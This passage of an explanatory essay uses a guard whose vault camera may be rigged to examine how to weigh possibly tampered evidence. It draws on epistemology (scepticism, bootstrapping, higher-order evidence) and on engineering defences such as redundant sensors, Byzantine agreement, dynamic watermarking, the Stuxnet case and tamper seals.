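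The scientists needn't choose the brain's experiences at random. But Huemer points out that they might want to give it pleasure, a sensation of purple, a work of art, or a joke, and few of these aims would lead them to simulate a bland life in the early twenty-first century. Their equipment would also have to run a vast program without noticeable delays or visible bugs. Huemer doesn't quantify any of this, but he concludes that ordinary, coherent experience counts heavily against the broad hypothesis.

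The real-world theory doesn't predict anyone's exact experiences either, since a person with reliable senses could have been living on Mars. Huemer therefore compares it with the brain-in-a-vat theory on the same general features of experience, such as objects that last and tables that keep supporting glasses. Both theories include lasting objects, since a vat is one, but only the real-world theory gives a reason to expect experience to match them.

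The obvious reply is to specify a deceiver who aims to imitate the ordinary world. The economist Bryan Caplan raised this in an online discussion of Huemer's *Knowledge, Reality, and Value*, and Huemer answered that there is "no free lunch". Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance that scientists are stimulating someone's brain, and that one in a million such teams would flawlessly simulate an ordinary life.

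| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of ordinary experience | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a vat, experiences unspecified | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
| Brain in a vat with a flawless ordinary life | 1 in 100 million | 1 | 1 in 100 million |

The extra detail makes the evidence a million times more probable and the hypothesis a million times less probable, so it gains nothing.

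The arithmetic is right, but ordinary experience is no longer evidence against the imitator, because its likelihood ratio is back at 1. The reply now rests entirely on the low prior, and so on a judgement about what deceivers are likely to want. Huemer relies here on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to alternatives when there is no reason to favour any of them.

That principle has a well-known difficulty. Suppose a 100-mile journey took between one and two hours. If every duration is equally likely, the chance that it took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. But if every speed from 50 to 100 miles an hour is equally likely, the chance is 2/3. Huemer prefers the second answer because speed explains duration, and he argues that in the brain-in-a-vat case, any natural way of dividing the possibilities favours the real world. That is plausible when nobody knows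 anything about the scientists running the vat.

It doesn't help the guard much, because the guard knows what thieves want. Almost every thief who rigs the camera will make it show a diamond, so the hypothesis that a thief is imitating an ordinary night is almost as probable as the hypothesis that a thief has rigged the camera at all. The guard has no reason to make its prior a million times lower. The attackers at Natanz likewise played back normal readings to hide what they were doing.

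Huemer allows for this difference. He writes that if a theory could explain only the sort of experience people really have, they would treat it as a serious theory, like Copernicus's, and not as a sceptical one. The theory that a camera is rigged is serious in this sense. A rigged camera also has consequences away from the screen, such as an empty pedestal, whereas the demon's deception has none that anyone could find.

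### Checking a gauge by reading it

An observer who wants something better than a prior may try to establish that a source is reliable by using it. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel showed how this can go wrong with an example that Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, takes up. Roxanne's fuel gauge works, but she has no reason to think that it does or that it doesn't. Each day she reads it and reasons as follows:

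1. The gauge reads "full".
2. So the tank is full.
3. So on this occasion the gauge matches the tank.

The reading varies from day to day, but the third line is always the same. After many days Roxanne concludes that the gauge has always been right and is therefore reliable, though she has never looked in the tank. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. The guard did the same thing when he or she counted every clean frame as another correct report.

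Vogel was criticising reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The gauge is in fact reliable, so the second line is justified under this theory, and the remaining steps are simple logic and a generalisation from many cases. Hardly anyone thinks Roxanne is justified in her conclusion, but it is surprisingly hard to say where she goes wrong.

Vogel himself suggested that nobody can use a rule for forming beliefs to establish that the same rule is reliable. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, objects that this blocks the argument too late. In Cohen's example, a person tests their colour vision by looking at coloured cards and noting that each card that looks red is red. If they may use their eyesight to establish that it has made no errors so far, it is odd to forbid only the last step, which is to infer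 from that record that their eyesight is reliable.

Cohen had earlier blamed theories that let a source justify beliefs before anyone has a reason to trust it. In the 2010 paper he argues instead that no step in the reasoning is faulty, but that it adds no justification. Anyone entitled to infer "it is red" from "it looks red" can do so before seeing a card. They can suppose that the card looks red, infer that it is red, and conclude that if it looks red, it is red. The same goes for every other colour. So they already had whatever justification they have for trusting their eyes, and looking at a hundred cards doesn't add to it, though they do learn the cards' colours.

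The drawback of this diagnosis is that it requires people to have some justification, before any experience, for believing that their senses are reliable, even though their senses could have been unreliable. Cohen concedes that this justification seems to come from nowhere, but thinks that anyone who isn't a sceptic has to accept something like it.

Titelbaum looks for what makes bootstrapping objectionable and finds it in what he calls a no-lose investigation. Someone plans to investigate a claim, and three things hold:

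- They have no justification for the claim beforehand.
- They know that the investigation will not justify them in denying it.
- They know that if the claim is true, the investigation will justify them in believing it.

His example is a king who has heard that a visiting jester is a great seducer. The king orders the jester to tell tales of his conquests, true ones if the rumour is true and convincing inventions if it isn't. The jester talks all evening, and every word happens to be true. It would be absurd for the king to think he had settled the matter, since he had ordered the favourable evidence himself.

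Vogel doubted that this was the fault, because some good ways of knowing can't give a bad result. People can tell that they are conscious, for example, and could never find that they aren't. Titelbaum answers that the consciousness case isn't a no-lose investigation, because nobody ever lacks justification for the claim and then acquires it.

Passing a check is evidence that a gauge is sound only if a faulty gauge could have failed it. If every sound gauge would pass an inspection and half of all faulty ones would fail it, a pass doubles the odds that the gauge is sound. Every faulty gauge would pass Roxanne's procedure, so even a thousand passes would not change the odds.

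An inspection is evidence against a particular fault only if that fault could make the inspection fail. Cohen admits that the check with the cards could have failed in one way, if their colours had seemed to flicker, so steady colours are slight evidence against erratic eyesight. But someone who always sees red as green would also have seen steady colours.

Roxanne can put a dipstick in the tank, and the guard can have someone open the vault, but nobody can independently check perception, memory and reasoning all together. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, the philosopher William Alston argued plausibly that the only way to show such basic sources reliable is to rely on them. Titelbaum also cites James Van Cleve's argument that any theory strict enough to rule out bootstrapping will allow scepticism. The case for doubting the senses as a whole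 is therefore stronger than the case for doubting one camera, which can be checked independently.

### Evidence against one's own reasoning

The guard has so far reasoned correctly about a doubtful camera, but an observer's own thinking can also be impaired by tiredness, a drug or deliberate interference. Philosophers call evidence of such impairment higher-order evidence, because it concerns how well someone has handled their other evidence.

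The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a pilot, Aisha, who correctly works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then she sees from her altitude that she is at risk of hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning while the person still feels clear-headed. Pilots who do this calculation at that altitude get it right only half the time. Her altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank, but it would be reckless to fly on without considering that she may have miscalculated.

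Christensen's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) gives an example in which the reasoning is pure logic. A volunteer in an experiment drinks a coffee and then answers a practice question: if all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, what must be true? The volunteer correctly and very confidently answers that Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then reveal that the coffee contained a drug that makes 80% of people get such puzzles almost always wrong, without noticing any difference.

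Evidence of this kind is unusual in two ways. Someone who learns that a red lamp is shining on a wall loses their reason for thinking the wall is red, but can still see that the belief was sensible before they knew about the lamp. The volunteer, by contrast, has to wonder whether the answer ever made sense. The effect also depends on whose thinking is in doubt. A friend who drank no coffee can know everything the volunteer knows and still be sure about Ferdinand. In the same way, a colleague on the ground could do Aisha's sum for her.

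The volunteer can't rule out the drug's influence by arguing, "My answer is right, so the drug can't have affected me." That repeats Roxanne's mistake, with the volunteer's own mind as the gauge. Many philosophers hold that to avoid this mistake, a person in this position must set aside the reasoning in question and judge from the circumstances alone. Aisha would then be about 50% confident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related argument by Sophie Horowitz. If it were rational for Aisha to stay confident on this flight, it would be rational on every such flight, and she could eventually cite her long run of "correct" answers as proof that altitude never affected her.

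### Should a perfect reasoner give way?

Aisha and the volunteer both reasoned correctly, so lowering their confidence takes them further from the truth. Philosophers disagree about whether even someone who never makes mistakes is rationally required to lower their confidence.

Christensen thinks it does. A flawless reasoner can receive strong evidence of having taken a drug that distorts reasoning. That evidence would be misleading, but rational people follow misleading evidence all the time because they can't tell that it is. Christensen accepts the odd result that such a reasoner grasps exactly what the evidence supports but isn't rationally permitted to believe it.

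In *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, Lasonen-Aarnio (2013) argues that this leads to conflicting rules. Suppose Aisha's instrument readings entail that she has enough fuel. One rule requires her to believe what her evidence entails. Another requires her to suspend judgement if she has good evidence that her thinking is impaired. Adding an exception to the first rule starts a regress, because she could also get evidence that she was misapplying the amended rule. Ranking the rules leads to the same regress, unless some rule is immune to doubt. But if one rule can be immune, the original one might as well be. Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that a belief can be rational even when its holder has what looks like strong evidence that it isn't.

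Conee says in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment* that some theories avoid this argument, though they face other problems that Lasonen-Aarnio raises. Her conclusion also has the uncomfortable consequence that Aisha could rationally be sure of her fuel while thinking that she had probably misjudged it. According to the encyclopedia, it would be shockingly irresponsible to set off with a plane full of passengers based on such a belief.

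In *Christensen on ideal rationality*, Wolfgang Schwarz rejects Christensen's claim on different grounds. He argues that an ideal reasoner doesn't reach logical truths by reasoning. Probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so a perfectly coherent person is certain of them without a proof. Evidence that their reasoning is unreliable is then irrelevant, since their certainty never depended on that reasoning.

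This defence covers logic and mathematics, and few real doubts are about those alone. In an earlier post, *Higher-order evidence and non-ideal rationality*, Schwarz considers someone whose memory is perfect but who has strong evidence that somebody has tampered with it. He says they should not trust it. More generally, he thinks ideal agents who don't know they are ideal should probably allow for the chance that they aren't. Ordinary people should usually become less confident when they learn that they may have made a mistake. Declan Smithies, a philosopher who has defended standing firm as the ideal, replied under the post that he too thinks people who fall short of the ideal should often set the doubtful reasoning aside.

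The disagreement therefore matters less to an overseer than it first appears to. No guard can know that their own mind works perfectly, and Christensen, Schwarz and Smithies all think that someone in that position should often become less confident in their conclusions. It is harder to say how much less confident, because a person who suspects interference with their memory usually lacks the kind of success rate that Aisha had to go by.

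### Doubting everything at once

Aisha has reason to doubt her arithmetic because she trusts her altimeter, remembers what hypoxia does, and infers from the two that she may be impaired. If she also doubted the altimeter, the memory and the inference, she would lose that reason.

An argument for doubting every faculty undermines itself, since anyone who follows it relies on their reasoning to conclude that they shouldn't rely on it. *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence* quotes Descartes's remark that people make mistakes even in the simplest matters of geometry. But we can only know that someone made such a mistake if someone else got the geometry right.

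Some philosophers conclude that evidence can never undermine all of a person's reasoning. The encyclopedia points out that this is hard to reconcile with doubt coming in degrees. If half of someone's faculties can be undermined but not all of them, it is unclear where the limit lies. Nor does the collapse of the argument prove that the faculties are sound. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus was content to let his arguments undermine themselves along with everything else, and compared them to a purgative drug that leaves the body with what it expels. But a person who has given up the argument can no longer use it as a reason to distrust anything in particular.

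Christensen and Katia Vavova distinguish two rules for when to give up a belief. The stricter rule is to give it up whenever one lacks a good independent reason to trust it. The milder rule is to give it up only when one has a good independent reason to think it mistaken. They argue that only the stricter rule leads to scepticism. The paralysed guard, who distrusts everyone a thief could have bribed, is following the stricter rule. Under the milder rule, the guard would need a specific reason for suspicion, such as an unexplained payment to the technician who inspected the camera. That prevents paralysis, but a thief who bribes the technician in cash may leave no such evidence.

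### Acting on appearances

The oldest objection to scepticism is that nobody could live by it. In the third century BC Colotes, a follower of Epicurus, raised it against Arcesilaus, the head of Plato's Academy, who recommended suspending judgement about everything. According to Plutarch's *Against Colotes*, Colotes asked why a man who suspends judgement doesn't walk off to a mountain when he wants a bath, or into the wall when he wants to go to the market.

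Plutarch answers that the bath appears to the sceptic to be a bath, and the door a door. An appearance and a desire are enough to make a person act, without a judgement that the appearance is true. Sextus says much the same in his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, where he writes that sceptics live by appearances. He lists four kinds of guidance that they follow without holding opinions: their natural capacity to perceive and think, feelings such as hunger and thirst, the laws and customs of their country, and the skills of a trade, which in his own case was medicine.

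The reply shows that a person can act without first refuting the demon. It helps the guard less, because the screen appears to show a diamond, and a guard who acts on that appearance is doing what the thief wants.

Carneades, who led the Academy in the second century BC, had a version that suits the guard better. Sextus reports his example of a man who enters a dark room, mistakes a coil of rope for a snake and jumps over it. When he turns back, it doesn't move, so he thinks it isn't a snake. But snakes are sometimes stiff with cold in winter, so he prods it with a stick, though Carneades never claimed that this leaves him certain. Carneades thought a first impression was enough for trivial matters, that more important ones required an impression with which nothing else conflicts, and that people should examine every part of the impression when their happiness was at stake.

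## Cross-checking and testing the sensors

The man in Carneades's dark room prodded the coil because prodding it could reveal a mistake that looking again might repeat. A guard who doubts a camera can likewise compare it with other sensors, or change something in the vault and see whether the picture changes as it should. Either method can get the guard past the limit of 1/t, as long as the thief hasn't also tampered with the other sensors or prepared for the test.

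### What more cameras add

Suppose three cameras watch the diamond, and a thief who takes it has a 5% chance of rigging each one, independently of the others. The chance that all three are rigged is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. Clean frames from all three can then favour "safe" by a factor of up to 8,000, compared with at most 20 for one camera. A single frame from each of the three gives a factor of about 4,600.

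Now suppose the three cameras send their pictures through one controller, and the thief has a 2% chance of taking it over. The chance that all three screens show a false diamond is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0201

and the limit falls to about 50. A fourth camera on the same controller would raise it only from 49.7 to 50.0. Halving the thief's chance of taking over the controller would raise it to 99, so the guard should spend money on the controller before buying more cameras.

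The Natanz plant had a shared weakness of this kind. Its centrifuges ran in groups of 164 called cascades, and according to Langner, a single industrial controller handled the valves and pressure sensors of up to six cascades. An operator could have compared dozens of pressure readings without finding a discrepancy, because they all passed through the same infected controller.

It is also doubtful that a thief's chances of rigging each camera are independent. The 5% might mean that attempts to rig a camera usually fail, in which case three cameras are much harder to rig than one. But it might mean that one thief in twenty knows how to rig any camera of this make. All three would then be rigged 5% of the time, and the limit would be back at 20. Using cameras of different makes, with separate cables and different maintenance firms, makes it less likely that one skill or one bribe will defeat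 them all.

Unlike a random fault, someone who has beaten one safeguard has a reason to try to beat the next. *Locks and Alarms* describes the gang that stole £14 million in diamonds from a safe deposit company in Hatton Garden, London, in 2015. The ringleader had posed as a telephone engineer to tamper with the security system, and the gang then used a mobile phone jammer to block the alarm signal.

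When the cameras disagree, how far to trust the majority depends on how likely a thief is to have rigged each camera. Suppose two show the diamond and one shows an empty pedestal. If each camera has an independent 5% chance of being rigged after a theft, this result is about three times as probable if the diamond is safe, because one honest mistake is more likely than two rigged cameras. The chance of theft falls from 5% to just under 2%. But if the thief has a 20% chance of rigging each camera, the same result is 3.5 times as probable after a theft, and the chance of theft rises to about 16%, even though most of the cameras show the diamond.

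### How many false reports a group can survive

Engineers often have no good estimate of t, so they look for guarantees that hold whatever the adversary does, as long as at most a certain number of sensors are compromised.

The simplest guarantee comes from the median, the middle value when readings are put in order. Suppose five gauges measure the same pressure, and three honest ones read 100, 101 and 102. If an adversary makes the other two read 500, the average rises to about 261, but the median is 102. The adversary can't push the median above 102, because that would take three readings above 102 and the adversary controls only two. For the same reason, the median can't fall below 100. An adversary who controlled three of the five gauges could put the median anywhere. In general, the median stays within the range of the honest readings as long as fewer than half the readings are false,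 so tolerating f false gauges requires at least 2f + 1 gauges in total.

This argument assumes that everyone sees the same five readings. A faulty instrument or a dishonest colleague might give different people different information. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), studied this case through a story about generals who surround a city and communicate only by messenger. The commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All the loyal lieutenants must end up following the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he sent.

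Three generals can't manage this if one is a traitor. Suppose the first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, while the second lieutenant reports hearing "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and the first lieutenant can't tell which. He has to attack if the commander is loyal, so he must attack in both cases. By the same reasoning, a second lieutenant who did hear "retreat" must retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

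The problem has a solution with four generals. Each lieutenant tells the other two what he heard, then follows the majority of the three orders he now has. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal one still has at least two copies of the true order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they end up with the same three orders and make the same choice.

A group that exchanges unsigned messages needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f traitors. Lamport and colleagues prove this by contradiction. If a group of 3f members could tolerate f traitors, three generals could each simulate a third of that group and reach agreement despite one traitor among them, which is impossible.

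This threshold disappears if the generals sign their messages and traitors can't forge a loyal general's signature. If a treacherous commander signs both "attack" and "retreat", the lieutenants can show each other the two orders and see that he is the traitor. Three generals can then cope with one traitor among them, and signed messages work for any number of traitors.

Agreement doesn't guarantee truth, though. Four guards who compare notes about one rigged camera will agree that they all saw a diamond, whether or not it was there. Lamport and colleagues point out that if an input device is faulty, their method ensures only that every computer uses the same value, which may be meaningless. A missile defence system therefore needs several radars as well as several computers.

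### Sensors that measure different things

Voting is simple when every gauge measures the same pressure, but most systems combine different kinds of sensors. If a train is coasting at constant speed, its speed can be calculated from repeated position readings, but its position can't be determined from speed readings alone. Engineers call a system observable if its sensor readings over time determine its complete state, which for the train means both position and speed.

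Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out when a controller can recover a system's state even when an adversary feeds arbitrary values into q of its sensors. The system must stay observable after any 2q sensors are removed, which means that any two different states must give different readings on more than 2q sensors.

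Suppose an adversary can falsify at most q sensors, and two states, A and B, differ on exactly 2q sensors. If A is true, the adversary can make q of those sensors show what they would show in B, while the other q still fit A. The readings would be the same if B were true and the adversary had falsified the other q, so no method can determine from the readings which state is true. If A and B differ on more than 2q sensors, this can't happen, because each sensor on which they differ would have to be falsified in one case or the other, and the adversary can falsify at most q in each.

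Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, describe what remains when there are fewer sensors. If the system stays observable only after the removal of any q, the controller can narrow the state down to a finite set of candidates. If it doesn't manage even that, there may be infinitely many. For the train, with one false sensor, this gives:

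| Sensors | What the controller can work out |
|---|---|
| Three for position, one for speed | The true state |
| Two for position, one for speed | At worst, two candidates |
| One for position, two for speed | The speed, but not the position |

In the second row, one position sensor might put the train 500 metres ahead of the other. The speed sensor is consistent with both, so it can't show which is right. Voting among the candidate states can also fail, because with so few honest sensors the false state may get more votes than the true one. Tan and colleagues therefore look for a control action that keeps the system safe in every state consistent with the readings. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) looks for a state that several groups of sensors all indicate, and works out when attackers could make several groups indicate a false one.

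A controller can correct for false sensors only if they make up less than half the total. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all linear systems reach this limit, so a controller with five sensors could usually correct for two false ones. But "almost all" here means almost all systems with randomly chosen numbers. In real equipment, some of those numbers are often exactly zero, as when a speed sensor doesn't measure position, and the train with two position sensors and one speed sensor can't correct for even one false sensor.

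It can also take a long time to work out how many attacks a particular system can tolerate. The straightforward method checks every combination of sensors, and with 30 sensors there are more than a billion. There are faster methods for recovering the state, but they need stronger assumptions about the system.

### False readings that fit the model

Many industrial plants check for problems by comparing each sensor reading with the value that a model of the plant predicts. The difference is called the residual. A broken gauge usually produces large residuals, but false readings produce no unusual residual if they are consistent with something the plant could really have done.

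If an adversary adds 500 metres to every position reading on the train from the moment the system starts, the readings describe a possible train half a kilometre ahead of the real one, moving at the right speed and responding correctly to the brakes. Making the alarm more sensitive wouldn't help, because the residuals are the same as they would be without the attack.

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, show that an attack is undetectable when the readings it produces could also have come from normal operation. Their results favour monitors that also check each moment's readings against the last, because a monitor that checks only whether the readings at one moment are consistent with each other will miss any attack that alters how the plant changes. Following the plant over time makes an attack much harder to hide, since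 a false water level has to rise and fall as the pumps would make it.

However, they assume an attacker who knows the system completely, and such an attacker can sometimes fool the better monitor too. In their simulations, the attacker used one undetectable attack to steal water from a reservoir and another to destabilise a small power grid.

In these cases the readings are equally likely under the attack and under normal operation (a likelihood ratio of 1), but a sensor the attacker hasn't reached, such as a person standing beside the track, could still expose the false train.

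### When most of the data are false

Once half the readings are false, voting cannot guarantee the right answer. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) explains why. If half the readings cluster around 100 and the other half around 200, with the same spread, nothing in the data shows which cluster is real. But a learner that reports both answers will be right about one of them.

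Suppose only 20% of the readings are real. For a false cluster to be as convincing as the real one, the adversary has to make it about as large. The other 80% of the readings are enough for four such clusters, so the learner faces about five candidates. The adversary could spread the false readings out instead, but those near the real cluster would do little harm and those far away would be easy to set aside.

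Charikar and colleagues prove that this idea, which they call list-decodable learning, works for a wide range of problems, including estimating averages of data with many dimensions. The error of the best answer on the list grows roughly as one over the square root of the share of real data, so going from 20% real data to 5% would about double the error.

The idea comes from the theory of noisy communication. *List Learning with Attribute Noise* (2020) traces it to work by Peter Elias and John Wozencraft in the 1950s. When a message is too garbled to recover with certainty, a decoder can return a short list of messages that might have been sent.

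A small trusted sample can then select from the list of candidates, because the number of trusted readings needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. If each reading ruled out half of the remaining candidates, four would be enough to choose among sixteen. A guard with a month of conflicting camera footage, alarm logs and informants' reports might be left with five possible accounts of what happened. A few reliable inspections could be enough to choose between them, even if another thousand doubtful reports were not.

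The proofs assume that the real readings are independent samples from one well-behaved source, and that the learner knows roughly what share of the data is real. The trusted readings must also be beyond the adversary's influence. For example, if the thief controls which nights the guard visits the vault, the guard's inspections are filtered evidence too.

### Challenges and known inputs

A recording can't show something that hadn't happened when the thief made it. Suppose the vault has a lamp that the guard can switch from a desk. Each second for seven seconds, the guard tosses a coin to decide whether the lamp should be on or off, then checks that the picture brightens and darkens to match. There are 128 possible patterns, so an old recording has a one in 128 chance of matching by luck.

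If every rigged camera plays a recording, passing one challenge raises the limit on clean frames from 20 to 2,560. But if one in ten thieves who rig the camera can paste a diamond into the live picture, the limit is only about 187, because those thieves pass every time. The challenge almost eliminates the danger from recordings, but it doesn't test for altered live footage, so the limit can't exceed 200 however long the pattern is.

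Challenges can also depend on a secret key. *MoSign* (2026) uses this approach in virtual reality, where an attacker might impersonate a user by replaying a recording of their movements. The system calculates a pattern from the key, the current time period and a number used only once, then hides the pattern in the user's motion. In tests, it rejected every recording replayed after the period had ended or in a different session.

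The protection depends on the attacker not having the key, which the thief who telephoned the art gallery got just by asking.

An engineer can also test a gauge by causing a change whose effect is predictable. If opening a valve slightly should lower the pressure by two units, the gauge's reading should fall by the same amount. This tests the gauge together with the wires that connect it to the screen. As with calibration, the test works only if the adversary can't tell when it is happening.

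What a test checks also matters. The flashing lamp shows that the picture is live, but the result would be the same if the diamond had been replaced with a glass copy.

### Random signals in a control system

Some engineers propose testing a plant continuously, by adding a small random signal to every command. They call the signal a watermark. Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016), in *Dynamic Watermarking*, give the theory, which covers even a controller whose sensors are all malicious. In their simplest case, the plant follows the rule

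next state = a × current state + b × command + noise

where the controller knows a and b. It chooses each command by a fixed formula from the latest readings, then adds a random amount.

Without that random amount, an adversary who controls the sensor can work out every command, because the adversary supplied the readings and may know the formula. The adversary can then ignore the real plant and report readings from a simulated one, with made-up noise. The controller cannot tell this noise from real noise.

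With the watermark, the controller can run two checks. First it subtracts from each reading the part that the model and the formula explain, which should leave the watermark and the noise. Then it also subtracts the watermark, which should leave only the noise. Each time, it compares the variance (the average squared size) of the remainder with what it should be.

Suppose b is 1, the noise has a variance of 4, and the watermark has a variance of 1. The two checks then give:

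| What the sensor reports | Watermark left in (should be 5) | Watermark subtracted (should be 4) |
|---|---|---|
| The real state | 5 | 4 |
| A recording from the same plant | 5 | 6 |
| A simulation with normal noise | 4 | 5 |
| A simulation with its noise reduced to 3 | 3 | 4 |

The recording passes the first check because it contains an old watermark of the right size. It fails the second because subtracting today's watermark adds variation instead of cancelling the old one. In the last row, the adversary has adjusted the noise to pass the second check, and so fails the first.

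Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that if a sensor keeps passing both checks, the average squared size of any distortion it adds to the plant's noise must be zero in the long run. A real controller has to decide in finite time, so it needs a threshold and will raise some false alarms.

The proof also assumes that the watermark is secret, that the controller has an accurate model of the plant, and that the actuators (the valves and motors that carry out commands) have not been compromised.

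Pasqualetti and colleagues concluded that, against the attacker they model, a monitor that injects test signals can detect nothing that a passive monitor would miss, even if the attacker doesn't know the signals. This seems to contradict the earlier result, but the two are compatible, partly because this attacker can also interfere with the plant itself.

The other reason is that an adversary can alter real readings without replacing them. The false train's position is the real position plus 500 metres, so it still speeds up and slows down with every random command. This leaves the watermark intact, and both checks pass. In a plant that returns to equilibrium by itself, the offset would fade unless the adversary kept renewing it, and the checks would catch the renewals. But nothing pulls a train back to a fixed position, so the offset can last. Satchidanandan and Kumar's guarantee that the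 reported state stays close to the real one applies only to plants that return to equilibrium this way.

A stronger watermark is easier to check for but disturbs the plant more. In the example, the watermark would increase the average squared size of the plant's state by 25%. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) describes the same trade-off and gives a result that makes the performance loss easier to calculate. *DynaMark* (2025), a system for industrial machine tools, uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to adjust the watermark during operation.

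### What might have exposed Stuxnet

Researchers first designed these watermarks to catch deceptions like Stuxnet's looped recording. As *DynaMark* explains, readings replayed from similar operating conditions leave residuals that look statistically normal, so an ordinary alarm would miss them. But a 21-second loop should have been detectable even without a watermark, because real noise doesn't repeat itself. A program that compared each reading with the one from 21 seconds earlier would have found a perfect match every time.

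Either check would have had to run on a machine that Stuxnet hadn't infected. Langner describes how the malicious code sat between the plant's legitimate control program and its electrical inputs and outputs. From there it could have read any watermark in the commands and stopped it from reaching the valves, so operators could not have relied on the signal being secret or the actuators being honest. A fixed loop would still have failed the test, but a more complex program could have calculated a convincing response.

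The pressure attack also targeted the plant's protection system, which was meant to stop faults in individual centrifuges from disrupting the rest. The attackers controlled this system, so operators could not rely on it to catch what they had missed.

Evidence that didn't pass through the controllers was harder to hide. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) uses inspection reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency. By early 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one section of the plant, and around then it replaced about 1,000 centrifuges. Officials said up to 10% of the centrifuges might fail in a normal year, but these losses were greater than expected. Uranium production rose over the same months, so production figures alone would have made the plant appear to be doing well.

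The counts showed that many machines had probably broken, but not why. Badly made parts were another possible cause, though it was then unclear why the machines had run for so long before failing. The program provided separate evidence about the target. One of its attack sequences returned the motors to 1,064 hertz, almost exactly the standard frequency for Iran's centrifuges. But Albright and colleagues couldn't confirm that the plant used the types of motor controller that the program looked for. They concluded that Stuxnet was a reasonable but unconfirmed explanation for the damage.

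### Seals

A guard can also put a seal on the vault door. The seal is supposed to show afterwards if someone has been inside. It doesn't keep anyone out, as a lock does, or raise an alarm when someone enters. Inspectors use seals on nuclear material, ballot boxes, cargo containers and medicines.

Roger Johnston, who led a team that tested seals at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, thought most of them were bad at revealing tampering. His summary sheet *Anti-Evidence Seals* describes current seals as "VERY easy to spoof". Careful inspection can make up for some of their weaknesses, but it takes a lot of work and training. If a thief can open the vault and leave a normal-looking seal 80% of the time, finding such a seal multiplies the odds that no one has broken in by no more than 1.25.

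Opening a door with an ordinary seal leaves evidence, such as a broken wire or a torn label, but a thief can repair the damage or fit a counterfeit seal before an inspector arrives.

Johnston's alternative, the anti-evidence seal, contains secret information from the start, and opening the door erases it. Instead of hiding damage, a thief would have to restore information the seal no longer contains. A perfect copy of the seal's case wouldn't help, because it wouldn't contain the secret.

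This design can also guard against lazy or dishonest inspectors. Johnston considered it a major problem that inspectors claim to have checked seals when they haven't, and he wrote that anti-evidence seals could automatically verify that a check had taken place. For example, the seal could display a changing code that an inspector could report correctly only by looking at it.

The sheet also says that the seals will be reusable and need only a few dollars' worth of parts, but these are the inventor's own claims, and it gives no test results. The idea works only if the thief cannot read the secret before the seal erases it, get in without triggering the erasure, or obtain the secret from whoever keeps the matching copy. Even then, an intact seal would show only that nobody had opened the vault since the guard attached it, and the diamond could already have been missing by then.

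## Choosing what to do while the doubt remains

A guard can decide whether to check on the diamond without knowing whether it is still there. Suppose that opening the vault to inspect it costs 2, an unnoticed theft costs 1,000, and an inspection always reveals a theft in time to recover the diamond. If p is the chance of theft, waiting costs 1,000 × p on average, so the guard should inspect whenever p is above 2/1,000, or 0.2%.

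### When a camera can replace an inspection

With a 5% chance of theft and no camera, the expected loss from waiting would be 50, so the guard would inspect. One clean frame from a camera that nobody could have tampered with lowers the chance of theft to 0.05%. The expected loss from waiting then falls to about 0.5, and the guard can stay at the desk.

If t is 5%, the 1/t limit keeps the chance of theft above about 0.26%. The expected loss from waiting is then at least 2.6, so the guard should inspect no matter how long the screen has shown a diamond.

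This camera changes the guard's beliefs a great deal but is worth nothing for this decision, because the guard would inspect with or without it. An untampered camera would be worth about 1.4, because the guard would open the vault only on seeing an empty pedestal, and the average loss would fall from 2 to about 0.6.

Small changes in the numbers can reverse the answer:

| Case | Lowest chance of theft the camera can reach | Inspect above | Can clean footage be enough? |
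|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.26% | 0.2% | No |
| t is 1% | 0.05% | 0.2% | Yes |
| Prior chance of theft is 1% | 0.05% | 0.2% | Yes |
| Inspection costs 3 | 0.26% | 0.3% | Yes |
| t is 1%, but a theft costs 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.02% | No |

With the original prior and losses, the guard should inspect if t is above about 3.8% and wait if it is below. A guard is unlikely to know t that precisely, but a mistake near the threshold loses little. If t is really 3%, an unnecessary inspection wastes about 0.4. Far from the threshold, only waiting by mistake can lose much, because a needless inspection never wastes more than 2, while waiting loses 26 on average if t is really 50%. A guard who is 90% sure that t is 1% but thinks it might be 50% should therefore inspect.

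### When both choices could end badly

These calculations use expected utility, which means weighting each outcome by its probability. They need a value for t, and the guard may have little basis for one. Decision theorists have proposed other rules that rely less on exact probabilities, and a second danger shows how they differ. Suppose a thief may be hiding near the vault, waiting for the guard to open it. The losses are:

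| | Diamond safe | Diamond stolen | Thief waiting outside | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Inspect | 2 | 2 | 1,002 | 1,002 |

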